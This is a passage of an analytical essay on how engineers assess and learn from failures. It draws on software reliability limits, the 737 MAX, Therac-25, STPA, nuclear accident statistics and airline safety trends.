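Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. If engineers begin by treating every failure rate as equally likely, a program that has run for t hours without failing has a t/(t + s) chance of running for another s hours without failing. After a year without failure, it has an even chance of surviving a second year and about a 1 per cent chance of surviving another hundred. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that engineers can claim on scientific grounds "relatively modest".

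The limit is less severe for software that rarely has to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers could test it to the same standard in about 1.3 years. Testing can't be sped up this way for flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second, and the reliability of models that learn from data is even harder to establish. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all. All these figures also assume that the test resembles ordinary use, an assumption Boeing's engineers got wrong.

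### Why airliners are safe anyway

Airliners very rarely crash, even though such limited tests should not be enough to show in advance that a new one is safe. Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that most of what engineers know about a new airliner comes from experience with older ones, because manufacturers change their designs slowly and airlines fly them in large numbers for decades. Manufacturers were slow to adopt composite materials, for example, because abandoning aluminium meant giving up decades of knowledge about how it ages. In 1980 the head of the FAA told Congress that understanding aircraft was "a fifty-, sixty- or seventy-year process".

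Airliners accumulate operating experience much faster than nuclear reactors. Suppose 10,000 similar airliners each fly 3,000 hours a year, for a total of 30 million hours. Ten years without a particular failure would show that it happens less than once in 100 million hours. Showing that it happens less than once in a billion hours would take a century. If 400 nuclear reactors ran continuously, they would take 30 years to accumulate about 105 million hours, which the airliners would reach in three and a half years. Reactors also vary more in design, so engineers learn less about one reactor from experience with another.

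Downer acknowledges that thousands of people have died in the accidents that learning from service depends on. The nuclear industry could hardly use the same method, because few people would accept the meltdowns it would require.

It is harder to tell how much slow design change has contributed to the airlines' safety record, because airliners also have duplicate systems, frequent inspections and unusually thorough accident investigations. To isolate the effect of slow design change, researchers could compare the early safety records of radically new airliners with those of cautiously updated models that had similar crews and maintenance.

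Slow change also does not protect against ordinary carelessness. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer considered the accident ominous because simple, preventable errors in manufacturing or maintenance rarely endanger modern flights.

### Fukushima as an exception

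A meltdown should reduce people's confidence in the calculations that made meltdowns look extremely unlikely. Downer argues that Fukushima left this confidence mostly unchanged, because experts and officials explained the accident in ways that did not cast doubt on the calculations for other reactors. Some said the safety assessment had not really failed, since the tsunami was larger than the plant was built to withstand. Some thought the accident had little relevance to other plants, because the reactors were old or Japanese regulation was unusual. Others blamed people for not following the rules, or admitted that the assessments had been wrong but said experts had since corrected them.

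Any of these explanations could be true, and the collusion that Japan's parliament found supports the one about regulation. But if experts treat every accident as an exception, as Soviet officials treated Chernobyl, no accident can count as evidence against their estimates.

The world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years by 2011. If a serious meltdown happened once in 100,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least three by then would be about 1 in 2,200. If it happened once in 10,000, the chance would be about 18 per cent. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima are therefore hard to reconcile with the lower rate but not with the higher one. Analysts who exclude Chernobyl as Soviet and Fukushima as Japanese would have only one accident to explain, which has about a 13 per cent chance even at the lower rate. To be consistent, they would also have to exclude the years in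 which Soviet and Japanese reactors ran safely.

### Bridges that became too slender

Engineers can also change a familiar design gradually until it is effectively a new one. In 1977 Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker described this pattern in major bridge failures, and the American engineer Henry Petroski later took up their idea. The first builders of a new type of bridge are cautious. As their bridges succeed, later designers make them longer or lighter, until an effect that was once too small to matter becomes dominant. Heavier suspension bridges had stood up well to wind, but the deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State was so slender that in 1940 a moderate wind twisted it until it broke.

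This qualifies Downer's advice to change designs slowly. A designer who compares each bridge only with the previous one may make many small changes and still end up far outside what engineers have tested, much as NASA's staff did when they accepted a little more O-ring damage each time.

The failures also seemed to come about 30 years apart. The usual examples are the Dee Bridge in England (1847), the Tay Bridge in Scotland (1879), the Quebec Bridge in Canada (1907), Tacoma Narrows (1940), and steel box-girder bridges in Wales and Australia (1970). One suggested reason is that a generation of engineers retires over about that period, and their successors inherit the design without knowing its original limits.

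The intervals between the failures are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. If the three middle failures had happened at random times between 1847 and 1970, the chance that every interval would be at least 28 years is about 1 in 1,400 ((1 − 112/123)^3). But bridges failed in other years too, and somebody chose which failures to list. The Quebec Bridge, for example, had a second fatal collapse in 1916, and including it would break the even spacing. If there were 20 notable failures between 1847 and 1970, there would be 1,140 ways to choose three of them, and on average about 0.8 of these sets would have intervals of at least 28 years by chance.

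On a 30-year cycle, the next failure was due around 2000. In June of that year, London's Millennium Bridge swayed so much under its first crowds that it closed within days. Its designers had overlooked how much walkers would push it sideways as they adjusted their steps to its movement, which fits Sibly and Walker's explanation well. But the bridge supports the 30-year cycle only if a wobble that injured nobody counts as a failure like Tacoma Narrows. The engineering details of each of the five cases make them reasonable evidence that engineers stretch successful designs too far, but five cases are very weak evidence for a 30-year cycle.

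### Did somebody know?

Aloha is a less convincing example of an epistemic accident than it first appears, because much of the missing knowledge already existed. According to the FAA, airlines had reported corrosion in the joints as early as 1970, and Boeing dropped the glued design in 1972. In 1974 Boeing advised airlines to look for fatigue cracks there, before any had appeared in service. By 1987 cracks had appeared at four places, and Boeing issued an alert that covered joints all around the fuselage. The FAA made the inspections compulsory for only one pair of joints, partly because of the work involved. The Aloha aircraft failed at another joint covered by Boeing's alert.

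The airline's own planes had shown warning signs. After the accident, investigators found bulging skin, popped rivets or flaking paint along the joints of almost every 737 it owned. They also found cracks in one joint that the airline had been required to inspect, and the specified test should have detected them. Flight Safety Australia's *Aloha 243* reports that another 737 that had spent much of its life on short island flights broke up over Taiwan in 1981, killing all 110 people aboard. The NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* gives the failure of Aloha's maintenance programme as the probable cause and also criticizes the FAA and Boeing.

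Downer replies that American accident reports conventionally assign blame, and that the airline said it had complied with the FAA's orders. He also argues that experts can see a warning without knowing what it means. The FAA partly agrees, saying that people knew the joints' history but did not fully understand its implications. The engineers' belief about the straps was reasonable but false. The accident was still avoidable, because an airline that properly carried out Boeing's recommended inspections would probably have found the cracks, whatever it believed about the straps.

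The Comet airliner is a clearer example of an accident caused by a gap in engineering knowledge than the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. De Havilland had pressurized a test cabin well over 10,000 times before it cracked, yet the aircraft lost in January 1954 had made fewer than 1,300 flights. The engineers had earlier loaded the same test cabin to about twice its normal pressure to prove its strength. This stretched the metal around the weak points and made it more resistant to fatigue than the cabins in service. Apparently nobody realized at the time that this had made the later test misleading. In the case of Tacoma Narrows, wind had already wrecked several light suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, but engineers had largely forgotten about them.

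Companies could also call an accident epistemic to excuse negligence. Downer admits this and offers no simple way to tell epistemic accidents from negligent ones. He points out that nobody penalizes scientists when later research overturns their ideas about cancer. But an aircraft manufacturer or airline has a financial interest in its beliefs staying unchallenged, and it holds most of the evidence about whether they were reasonable. A company that uses this defence should have to disclose its test results, service reports and internal warnings. Boeing's engineers could probably have used such evidence to defend their belief about the straps. Before the accident, Boeing also reviewed Aloha's maintenance and noted the poor condition of the airline's older 737s. The FAA's inspector was refused access to those findings, which would have been harder to defend.

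## Accidents as failures of control

The roof of the Aloha airliner tore off because its joints weakened in a way that engineers had not fully understood. Other losses happen even though every part does what its designers intended. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car-hire company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The devices worked as designed, but when customers took the cars on ferries, the ships' motion set them off, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

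Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has built a general theory around such cases, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In this theory, people keep a system safe by enforcing safety constraints, which are limits on its behaviour that prevent hazards. For example, aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart, and the power must never be on while someone can reach a high-voltage source. An accident happens when nothing enforces a constraint well enough. A broken part is one possible reason. Dulac and colleagues list others, including unsafe interactions between working parts, poor coordination between people who control the same process, and safeguards that weaken as an organization changes.

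In STAMP, "control" includes the laws, insurance and shared habits that govern what people do, as well as the interlocks and relief valves that govern a plant.

### The control loop

Leveson describes control as a feedback loop. A controller, which may be a person, a computer or a government agency, acts on a process and receives feedback about the result. To choose its actions, it needs a process model, which represents the current state of the process and how it can change. If the model is wrong, the controller can do harm even if no part of it has failed.

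On Mars Polar Lander, the constraint was that the descent engines had to stay on until the spacecraft reached the ground. The software's process model included whether the lander had touched down, and false signals from the unfolding legs made it wrong. According to Leveson and Thomas, such signals were expected but left out of the software requirements, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running when the legs unfolded. The programmers had started it early to spread out the processor's work. The engines stopped about 40 metres up, and on Mars a fall from that height ends at about 17 metres a second even from a standing start (√(2 × 3.7 × 40)), much too fast for a soft landing. Investigators could call this only the most probable cause, because the lander sent no data during its descent.

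People who supervise automatic equipment need a mental model of the equipment as well as of the process it controls. In 2012 a Tupolev airliner landed in a crosswind in Moscow, so softly that the switches on its wheels did not register the landing. The thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow an aircraft, therefore stayed shut. The pilots assumed the reversers would open as usual and applied high power to stop sooner. The power instead drove the aircraft forwards, and it hit an embankment.

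Leveson's method for finding such dangers in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts take each control action and look for four ways in which it could be unsafe. vanHoudt and Thomas (2025), in *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*, apply the method to a system that shuts down an airliner's engine if it sticks at high thrust while the pilots are abandoning a take-off:

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
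|---|---|
| Not given | The engine sticks at high thrust and the system does not shut it down |
| Given when harmful | The system shuts down the engine in flight |
| Wrongly timed or ordered | The shutdown comes after the aircraft is going too fast to stop on the runway |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The command ends before the engine has shut down |

Analysts then work out how each unsafe action could happen. For instance, the system might shut down an engine in flight if it wrongly registered the aircraft as being on the ground.

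### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, killing at least three. It could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it made by firing a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target. The essential constraint was that the strong beam must never run without the target in place. Separate electrical circuits enforced this constraint on an earlier model, the Therac-20. AECL left many of these interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

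In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software did not properly register a correction made during that time. The screen showed an electron treatment, but the machine fired the strong beam with no target in the way. It then stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. The video link to the treatment room was not working that day, so the operator could not see the patient. She pressed the key to continue, and he received a second overdose.

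The Therac-20 software contained the same error, but there it only blew fuses because separate interlock circuits stopped the beam. This comparison is unusually good evidence that the interlocks mattered, since both machines had the error but differed in what enforced the constraint.

AECL also failed to learn from reports. After the first overdose, in Georgia, it told the hospital that the machine could not have caused the injury. After the second, in Ontario, its engineers suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the fault. They modified the machine and claimed to have made it at least 100,000 times safer. Kroll and colleagues say that overconfidence in the design and poor risk assessment led people to ignore or discount the incidents.

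AECL had analysed the machine with a fault tree, a diagram that works back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The analysis excluded programming errors that remained after testing, so it could not include the error that injured the patients in Tyler. Therac-25 is a less clear example than Mars Polar Lander because its software contained mistakes that better testing might have found. It still supports Leveson's main point, because an independent interlock would have protected patients from undiscovered programming errors.

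### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, the first of them off Indonesia, killing 346 people in total. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up when it was already high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal tail. It acted when a vane on the fuselage indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such vanes, but MCAS used only one at a time.

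An STPA analysis begins with the losses that people want to prevent, in this case deaths and destroyed aircraft. The analysts next define hazards for the whole aircraft, such as flying too close to the ground. They then turn each hazard into a constraint, which here means that the aircraft must keep a safe distance from the ground. It follows that MCAS must not push the nose down when the angle is normal, and that the pilots must be able to overrule it. Finally, the analysts draw a diagram of the controllers and ask how each of them could break these constraints. With the benefit of hindsight, part of the result might look like this:

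| Controller | Unsafe control action | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS | Pushed the nose down when the angle was normal | One vane gave a false reading |
| Pilots | Stopped correcting too soon, or left the tail's electric motor on | The fault did not look like the one in their checklist |
| Boeing's managers | Did not tell pilots about MCAS before the first crash | They expected crews to treat any malfunction as a familiar fault |
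| FAA | Approved the design without fully examining MCAS | It relied on Boeing's employees for much of the analysis |

Each MCAS command could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. The pilots could move it back with a switch, but if the vane still gave a false reading, MCAS started again five seconds later. The limit on each command therefore did not cap the total movement. If the pilots undid only 1.5 degrees of each push, the tail would be 4 degrees out of position after four rounds. The blog post *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (Satcom Guru, 2019) questions why Boeing rated an MCAS malfunction "major" rather than "hazardous" when repeated commands could add up like this. The rating mattered because certification guidelines allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours and a hazardous one only once in 10 million.

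Such ratings depend on what engineers expect pilots to do. Rose (2024), in *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards*, shows that Boeing expected crews to recognize continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabilizer, a fault with its own checklist. Boeing also assumed, but did not write down, that a false MCAS command would look like this. In practice, the movement stopped and started. The false reading that triggered MCAS also set off a stall warning and made the airspeed displays disagree. Congressional investigators later found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS command in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

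The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. The Ethiopian pilots had received the instructions Boeing issued after the first crash, and they did switch off the tail's electric motor. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand, partly because they had left the engines at take-off power. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Better flying might have saved the aircraft, but Boeing had relied on crews to diagnose the fault quickly amid several alarms.

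Barkett and colleagues trace the design to competition with Airbus, whose A320neo pressured Boeing to update the 737 quickly. If regulators accepted the MAX as a version of the existing aircraft, airlines could avoid expensive simulator training, so Boeing had a financial reason to make MCAS seem unimportant. The software began as a minor system for rare conditions and gained more authority during development. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a similar system had worked well on a military tanker, but the tanker's version compared readings from two vanes.

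The FAA had delegated much of the safety analysis to Boeing employees, and its main source of feedback was the company it was supposed to control. Barkett and colleagues report that FAA managers overruled the agency's own engineers when the engineers raised concerns. The FAA's process model was out of date because its staff did not fully understand how MCAS had changed.

### What a list of broken parts would miss

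A list of the parts that failed on the 737 MAX would have one main entry, the vane. It would leave out MCAS, which did what its requirements said, as well as the missing training and the FAA's reliance on Boeing. In the fault-tree extracts that Rose reproduces, a probability below one in a billion appears next to a branch for bad inputs that cause an undetected false MCAS command. Another tree includes a failed vane as a cause of misleading airspeed and altitude. The pilots had to deal with the false command and the misleading readings at the same time.

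A list of failures was still useful. Engineers had long known that a single sensor can fail, and older methods are good at finding such weaknesses. If Boeing had correctly rated a false MCAS command as hazardous or worse, its ordinary procedures would probably have ruled out relying on a single vane. Boeing's main error was its assumption about how pilots would behave, and it might have avoided the accidents by testing that assumption properly, with or without STPA.

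The talk accompanies Lopes Rose's MIT thesis, which applies STPA to the systems involved in the crashes. It concludes that the method would have helped to check Boeing's assumptions about pilots and to identify new ones. That is plausible, but an analyst who knows about the crashes already knows which assumptions to question.

### From legislature to equipment

Jens Rasmussen, who described how work drifts towards the limit of safe performance, also showed that an accident can have causes far above the people doing the work. He divided the control of a hazardous technology into levels. Legislators are at the top, followed by regulators and industry associations, the company, its managers, its staff, and finally the work and equipment. Laws, plans and instructions pass down, and information about what is happening passes up. People at each level can make sensible decisions and still cause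 an accident if the information from below is missing.

This happened in Walkerton, Ontario, where contaminated drinking water killed seven people and made about 2,400 ill. According to Dulac and colleagues, the province had eliminated a government laboratory that tested water. Private laboratories took over the tests, but no rule required them to tell the responsible ministries when they found bacteria. Without this feedback, the health minister received no reports of trouble and thought the water was better than it was.

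Rasmussen and his colleague Inge Svedung turned the levels into a diagram for investigators, called an AcciMap. It has a row for each level. The investigator places each decision or event in its row and draws arrows to whatever it influenced. An AcciMap of the 737 MAX crashes might start with the law that allowed the FAA to delegate its work. From there, arrows would lead down through Boeing's wish to avoid simulator training to the single vane and the lowered nose.

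Leveson's control diagram shows which controls and feedback ought to exist, so a missing report like the one in Walkerton is easier to spot on it than on an AcciMap. An AcciMap, which shows what contributed to one accident, is better at recording influences that are not really controls, such as a competitor's new aircraft.

### Does STPA find more?

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison so far, STPA has found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. The older methods are usually fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts take each part and work out what would happen if it failed.

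*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), a report for the FAA, summarizes 60 uses of STPA in aviation. One of the most detailed examples is an engine shutdown system like the one in the earlier table. The system had already passed a standard safety assessment, independent reviews and two years of flight testing. Analysts using STPA found 30 further causes of unsafe behaviour, which led to several late design changes. In 2016 and 2018, both engines shut down on aircraft with equivalent systems that regulators had approved without STPA. Neither event caused an accident. Thomas and Van Houdt say that the flaws behind the shutdowns exactly matched those found with STPA by people who did not know about the events.

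This is much better evidence than an analysis done after a crash, but it does not show how many of the scenarios found with STPA could never have happened in practice. A second look also tends to find something new, whatever the method. Suppose a design has 100 flaws and each team finds 80 per cent of them. A second team using the same method could find 16 of the 20 flaws the first team missed, if the two teams' oversights were independent. To show that STPA is better, researchers would have to give similar teams the same design and the same number of hours.

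In a 2015 experiment, Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner had 21 students apply fault trees, FMEA and STPA to a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students found more software safety requirements with STPA, but beginners needed more time to use it. In a later case study of a car's collision-avoidance system, Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues found that FMEA and STPA gave broadly similar results. STPA seems better suited to software requirements, but the claim that it always finds more for less work looks too strong.

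For the FAA project, about 20 specialists from aviation authorities and NASA learned STPA and tried it on real systems. When they were asked whether it would catch the 737 MAX problems more reliably than current practice, 69 per cent said yes, 6 per cent said no, and the rest did not answer. These percentages are consistent with 11 yes answers and one no among 16 respondents. The specialists' opinions are useful because most had worked in certification, but they had just taken a course in the method. Thomas, who co-wrote the report, also co-wrote the STPA handbook.

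### Where the method falls short

STPA produces no probabilities. A team that finds 30 ways for a system to go wrong can rank them by how much harm they would do, but not by likelihood. A company with money to fix ten of them needs some idea of which are likely, and aviation regulators set numerical limits on the probability of many failures. Leveson and Thomas reply that software and people do not fail at random, so a failure rate for either makes little sense.

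Calculated probabilities can mislead, but they can be compared with events and corrected, whereas a list without probabilities is harder to test in this way. The maker of the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries expected a cell to release gas about once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013, two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more such events would have been less than about 1 in 20,000.

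The method also takes a lot of skill and labour. Thomas and Van Houdt recommend a team from several disciplines, led by someone who typically has years of experience on large STPA projects, and say that success is limited without proper training and leadership. Most safety analysis probably depends on skill in this way, but the dependence makes STPA harder to evaluate, because its supporters can attribute any missed hazard to an inexperienced team. Two teams may also draw different control diagrams, and if a diagram omits a controller, the analysis will probably omit that controller's actions.

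The theory itself has a similar problem. "Inadequate control" is as broad a term as "failure" used to mean any shortcoming. After any accident, an investigator can name a constraint that nobody enforced, so the theory is hard to refute. Its value depends mainly on whether it helps people find dangers before an accident, as it apparently did with the engine shutdown system.

Control diagrams can also leave out power and money. In a diagram of the 737 MAX, the FAA would normally appear above Boeing, with an arrow pointing down. But the FAA depended on Boeing's engineers for expertise, and the aviation industry could lobby Congress to change how the FAA worked. In October 2018, about three weeks before the Lion Air crash, a new law gave manufacturers a larger role in certifying their own aircraft.

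STAMP allows an analyst to include such pressures. Dulac and colleagues put budget cuts and launch targets into their model of the *Columbia* accident, and showed how meeting the schedule for one launch raised expectations for the next. But an analyst employed by a manufacturer or its regulator has little reason to draw an arrow in the diagram from the company to the legislature. Without that arrow, the analyst would never apply the four questions about control actions to lobbying.

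## Learning from accidents

In Leveson's theory, a controller needs feedback, and an accident is a very harmful form of it. If an industry learns from its accidents, they should become rarer, as airline accidents have. The record of nuclear power is harder to interpret, and even for airlines it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from studying accidents and how much from better engines, radar and training.

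### Fifty years of flying

In 2024, Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Jan Reig Torra estimated the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight, according to MIT News' *Study*. They count deaths per boarding because that is the risk passengers most want to know.

| Period | One death per |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
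| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by about 7 per cent a year, which halves it every decade. The figures include deliberate attacks as well as accidents. They leave out Covid-19, although the same paper links about 4,760 deaths to infections on aircraft between March 2020 and December 2022. Airlines carried roughly 16 billion passengers from 2018 to 2022, so crashes and attacks killed about 1,200 of them. Infections on otherwise uneventful flights therefore probably caused more deaths than crashes and attacks.

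It is too early to say whether the trend has continued. At the 2018–2022 rate, five billion boardings a year would result in about 365 deaths. The International Air Transport Association counted 72 deaths on board in 2023 and 244 in 2024. In 2025, an Air India crash killed 241 people on board, five months after the collision over the Potomac.

One crash can account for most of the measured risk of flying, even over five years. Barnett and Reig Torra divide the world's countries into three groups. In the two safest, the risk of death in 2018–2022 was about 1 in 80 million. Of the 153 passengers who died in those two groups, 123 were on one Chinese airliner. Without that crash, the risk would have been about 1 in 400 million.

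### Nuclear accidents

This problem is much worse for nuclear power. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) collected 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014 at power stations, mines, fuel plants and other nuclear facilities. They counted any unintended event that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. They gave each accident a cost in 2013 dollars, including evacuation, clean-up, lost production and $6 million for each death.

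The rate of nuclear accidents costing more than $20 million fell from the 1970s, dropped sharply after Chernobyl and then levelled off at two or three a year per thousand reactors, or about one a year worldwide. Counts that aren't divided by the number of reactors can mislead. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counted 0.55 incidents a year in the industry's early period and 3.6 a year between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but far more reactors were running by then.

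The typical accident also became cheaper. Among accidents costing more than $20 million, the median cost fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, though Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have started reporting more small accidents. The largest accidents, however, became much larger. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60 per cent of the total cost of all 174 accidents. The average cost of accidents up to the end of 2010 is less than half the average for the full list.

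The costs since 1980 roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an accident costs more than x million dollars is:

P(X > x) = (x / 20)^(−0.55)

By this formula, 28 per cent of the accidents above $20 million cost more than $200 million, 8 per cent more than $2 billion and 2 per cent more than $20 billion. With each tenfold increase in cost, accidents become only about 3.5 times rarer, so each tenfold cost range adds about 2.8 times as much to the total as the range below it. The total therefore grows without limit, and the mean is mathematically infinite. If the exponent were −2 instead, accidents would become 100 times rarer with each tenfold increase, each range would add only a tenth as much as the one below it, and the mean would be finite and useful.

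Real damage must have some limit, but nobody knows what it is, so the expected loss depends mostly on a guess about accidents worse than any that has happened. Wheatley and colleagues estimate the loss at about $1.5 billion a year if nothing worse than Fukushima can happen, and about $5.5 billion if an accident ten times as costly is possible.

We can't conclude much from a decade without a major accident either. In April 2015 they estimated a 50 per cent chance of an accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island within ten years. None seems to have occurred by late 2026, but their model gave about a 46 per cent chance of a gap that long (e^(−11.5/15)).

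They also argue that the worst accidents are a separate kind, which they call "dragon-kings". The four largest releases of radiation were far bigger than the pattern among smaller releases would predict, perhaps because an accident runs out of control once it passes a certain point. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) reaches the same conclusion. But the radiation analysis uses only 15 events, and one of the four largest is Three Mile Island, where people living nearby received very small doses. Most of what escaped there was inert gas, so a scale that only adds up radioactivity exaggerates the harm.

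Nuclear accidents have become rarer, and most now cost less. We can't tell whether nuclear power as a whole has become safer, because that depends on disasters, and there have been too few of them.

### Do organizations learn from failure?

An accident rate can fall without anyone having learned from accidents. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, tested for learning more directly by studying organizations that launch rockets into orbit, where a failure is hard to hide. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they examined more than 4,600 launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. Organizations that had failed before were less likely to fail later. After a year, organizations seemed to retain 89 per cent of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from a success.

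This may be partly an illusion, because the usual statistical method can find learning in random numbers. It predicts the result of each attempt from the numbers of past successes and failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, which lists Madsen and Desai's study among those using this approach, tested it on sets of 1,000 simulated attempts. Each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of failing, whatever had happened before. The method found a statistically significant effect about half the time, when it should have done so about one time in 20.

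This happens because the count of past failures stays the same between one failure and the next, while the count of successes rises. Each such run ends in a failure by definition, so the failure comes when the run's count of successes is highest. The estimated effect of successes is therefore to make failure more likely, and the calculation can fit the overall failure rate only if the estimated effect of past failures is to make it less likely.

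The same paper applied the method to American liver transplants. Deaths appeared to improve a hospital's later results, but the apparent improvement was only about half as large as in random data made to resemble the real records. A better test examined the next patient after someone had died within a day of surgery. That patient's risk of dying within a day was about 0.7 percentage points higher, on a base of just over 1 per cent.

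That test would miss any lesson that took months to put into practice, as lessons from a rocket failure usually do. Madsen and Desai's model also differs in some ways from the simple version, which may reduce the bias. But the faulty method tends to produce their main result even when nobody has learned anything, so the result needs to be replicated with a sounder method.

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, asked which accidents teach the most. They studied 310 American airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997, and sorted the causes in the official reports into 23 categories. They then measured how varied each airline's causes were:

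Diversity = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. An accident with a single cause scores 0, and one with four causes in four different categories scores 1.39 (ln 4). Airlines whose recent accidents each had more varied causes later had fewer accidents and incidents. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 0.9 fewer per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about 4.

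An airline executive gave the example of two accidents at his company. A pilot took off without de-icing the aircraft, and within a year a maintenance crew forgot to replace some engine covers. Because the accidents had nothing obvious in common, the airline looked further and found that both the pilot and the mechanics had been hurrying to meet its target for on-time departures. If both accidents had involved icing, the airline might only have retrained its pilots.

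The criticism of the launch study applies less to this finding, because Haunschild and Sullivan measured the variety of causes over the previous three years rather than using running totals. But the benefit appeared mainly at airlines that flew few types of aircraft. The number of causes in a report also depends on how hard the investigators looked, as Galison found, so some of the benefit may come from thorough investigations.

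Airlines learn less from near misses than from accidents. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined American carriers. According to the Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines, but after near misses only when the danger was obvious. NASA had behaved similarly. A few months before *Columbia* was lost, foam from the fuel tank of the shuttle *Atlantis* damaged one of its boosters. There was little follow-up because the flight counted as a success, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

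### Small injuries and large explosions

Many companies have tried to predict disasters by counting minor injuries. In 1931 H. W. Heinrich, the insurance man who devised the domino model, estimated that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Managers concluded that preventing small accidents would reduce large ones in proportion.

Heinrich's own claim was narrower. It covered accidents of the same kind, and he counted an injury as major if it was serious enough to report to an insurer or the state, even if it was far from fatal. Nobody can check his figures because the records are lost.

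Later evidence mostly goes against the proportional version. Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, cites American insurance figures in which claims under $2,000 fell by 34 per cent between 1999 and 2003, while those over $50,000 fell by only 7 per cent. In an earlier study, Barnett and Alexander Wang compared large American airlines and found that those with more non-fatal incidents had, if anything, a slightly lower risk of killing passengers. With about ten airlines, that could easily be chance, or it may be that careful airlines report more incidents.

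The explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, is the best-known warning against relying on injury rates. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a processing unit overfilled a 170-foot tower with liquid fuel, while the tower's gauge showed the level below 10 feet and falling. Fuel overflowed into an open vent stack, shot out of the top and formed a cloud, which exploded. The explosion injured about 180 people and killed 15, all of them contractors working in or near temporary offices that the company had put close to the unit.

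The refinery's injury rate the year before had been well below the industry average. But the US Chemical Safety Board found that the same vent system had released flammable vapour in eight serious incidents since 1994. A panel led by James Baker, a former secretary of state, concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken a good record on personal injuries for good process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases.

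Slips and cuts are far more common than explosions and have different causes, so a company can halve these injuries without affecting the risk of an explosion. Small events are useful as warnings when they could have become the disaster in question, as the eight releases of vapour and the close encounters between helicopters and airliners in Washington could have. A refinery that wants to avoid explosions should therefore count leaks, overdue inspections and alarms that fail when tested. There is little statistical proof that these measures predict explosions, because explosions are so rare, but the measures at least concern the equipment involved in them.

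### Investigators and confessions

The NTSB is one of two American institutions that get much of the credit for aviation's safety record. It investigates accidents but cannot write rules or punish anyone. It has been fully independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975. Independence matters because the FAA, which is part of the department, often contributes to accidents through its own decisions, and an agency is unlikely to judge itself harshly. The NTSB publishes its findings and recommendations, and the FAA must respond to the recommendations but may reject them. Plaintiffs cannot use the Board's conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages. People who want similar boards for artificial intelligence usually have the NTSB in mind.

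The other is confidential reporting, which began because of a crash in 1974. That autumn, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew who had not heard the warning made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

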